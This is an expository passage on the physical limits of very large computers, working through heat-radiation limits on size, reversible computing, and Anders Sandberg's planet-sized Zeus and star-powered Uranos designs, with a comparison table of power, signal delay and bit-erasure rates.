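Heat can limit a machine's size sooner than delay does. Suppose a ball of radius r produces P watts in every cubic metre and loses heat only by radiation. At a steady surface temperature T, the heat produced equals the heat lost:

(4/3)πr³ × P = 4πr² × σT⁴, so r = 3σT⁴ ÷ P,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant from the calculation for satellites. The brain produces about 13,000 watts per cubic metre. At that density, a ball with a surface at 300 kelvin could be only 10 centimetres in radius. At 1,000 kelvin, near the limit for molecular machinery, it could be 13 metres.

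A ball 300 kilometres wide could radiate 1.3 × 10^14 watts at 300 kelvin, about seven times humanity's energy use. At the brain's efficiency, that would support as much computation as 6.5 trillion brains, and signals could cross the ball in a millisecond. But the ball has room for more than a million times that many brains, so its active parts would have to be very sparse or use very little energy. Pumped coolant and external radiators would help, though the pipes would take up space and might push the processors farther apart.

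Reversible computing would reduce the heat, leaving mainly the heat from correcting errors. If an energy barrier E protects each bit, the rate of thermal errors is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of 10^-19 joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, cooling from 300 to 100 kelvin makes thermal errors about 10^21 times rarer. Cosmic rays and faulty parts would still cause errors in a cold machine.

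### Planets and stars as computers

Sandberg combined these ideas in a design called Zeus, a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A solid ball of diamond could not be much larger, because above a radius of about 9,760 kilometres its gravity would crush the bonds between its atoms. Zeus would use reversible circuits at 4 kelvin. A shield would protect it from radiation, and its fusion reactors would be outside the shield.

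Most of the computer's volume would be wiring. In Sandberg's design, each processing node is a cube 0.3 millimetres wide, connected to about 100 others, and one connection in a hundred is long-distance. The long-distance connections would take up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Like the brain's cortex, the nodes would form a surface layer, which would be only 1,350 metres thick.

Sandberg estimates 5 × 10^37 nodes and up to 10^49 operations per second, but a layer of that thickness has room for only 5 × 10^28 nodes. If each node performed one operation per picosecond, the layer would perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second, though a node could contain many processors.

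At 4 kelvin, Zeus could radiate only 10 gigawatts. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second, so at most one operation in 200 million could erase a bit. With hardware that performed 10^12 operations per joule, the same power would support 10 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, no more than ten large data centres could support. Zeus's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on reversible logic, which nobody has built at a comparable scale.

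A star-powered computer would have much more energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed surrounding the Sun with solar collectors to capture most of its 4 × 10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses. Sandberg's version, Uranos, is a swarm of separate structures at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would use 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms, which is almost all the material outside the Sun in the solar system, apart from hydrogen and helium. The builders would have to take whole planets apart, and the swarm would need to maintain itself.

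Estimates of how much such a machine could compute depend mainly on its efficiency. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites one estimate of 10^42 operations per second, which assumes 10^-16 joules per operation, and another of about 10^47 at the Landauer limit. Colder radiators would allow more bit erasures per joule, but they need more area and must stay warmer than the 2.7-kelvin sky. Sandberg calculates that the best shell for erasing bits would be 26 light-days from the Sun.

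| Machine | Width | Time for a signal to cross | Power | Maximum erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 metres | 1 millisecond | 20 watts | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| Ball at 300 kelvin | 300 kilometres | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10^14 watts | 4.5 × 10^34 |
| Zeus, at 4 kelvin | 18,000 kilometres | 60 milliseconds | 10^10 watts | 2.6 × 10^32 |
| Uranos, at 395 kelvin | 300 million kilometres | 17 minutes | 3 × 10^25 watts | 7.9 × 10^45 |

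(Sandberg's power for Uranos is lower than its stated assumptions imply, since converting 30 percent of the Sun's output would give 1.2 × 10^26 watts.)

Zeus is small enough to act as one mind at a human pace. In Uranos, a message between two distant parts would take 11 minutes on average, so as a single mind it would think thousands of times more slowly than a person. It would make more sense as an enormous number of separate minds.
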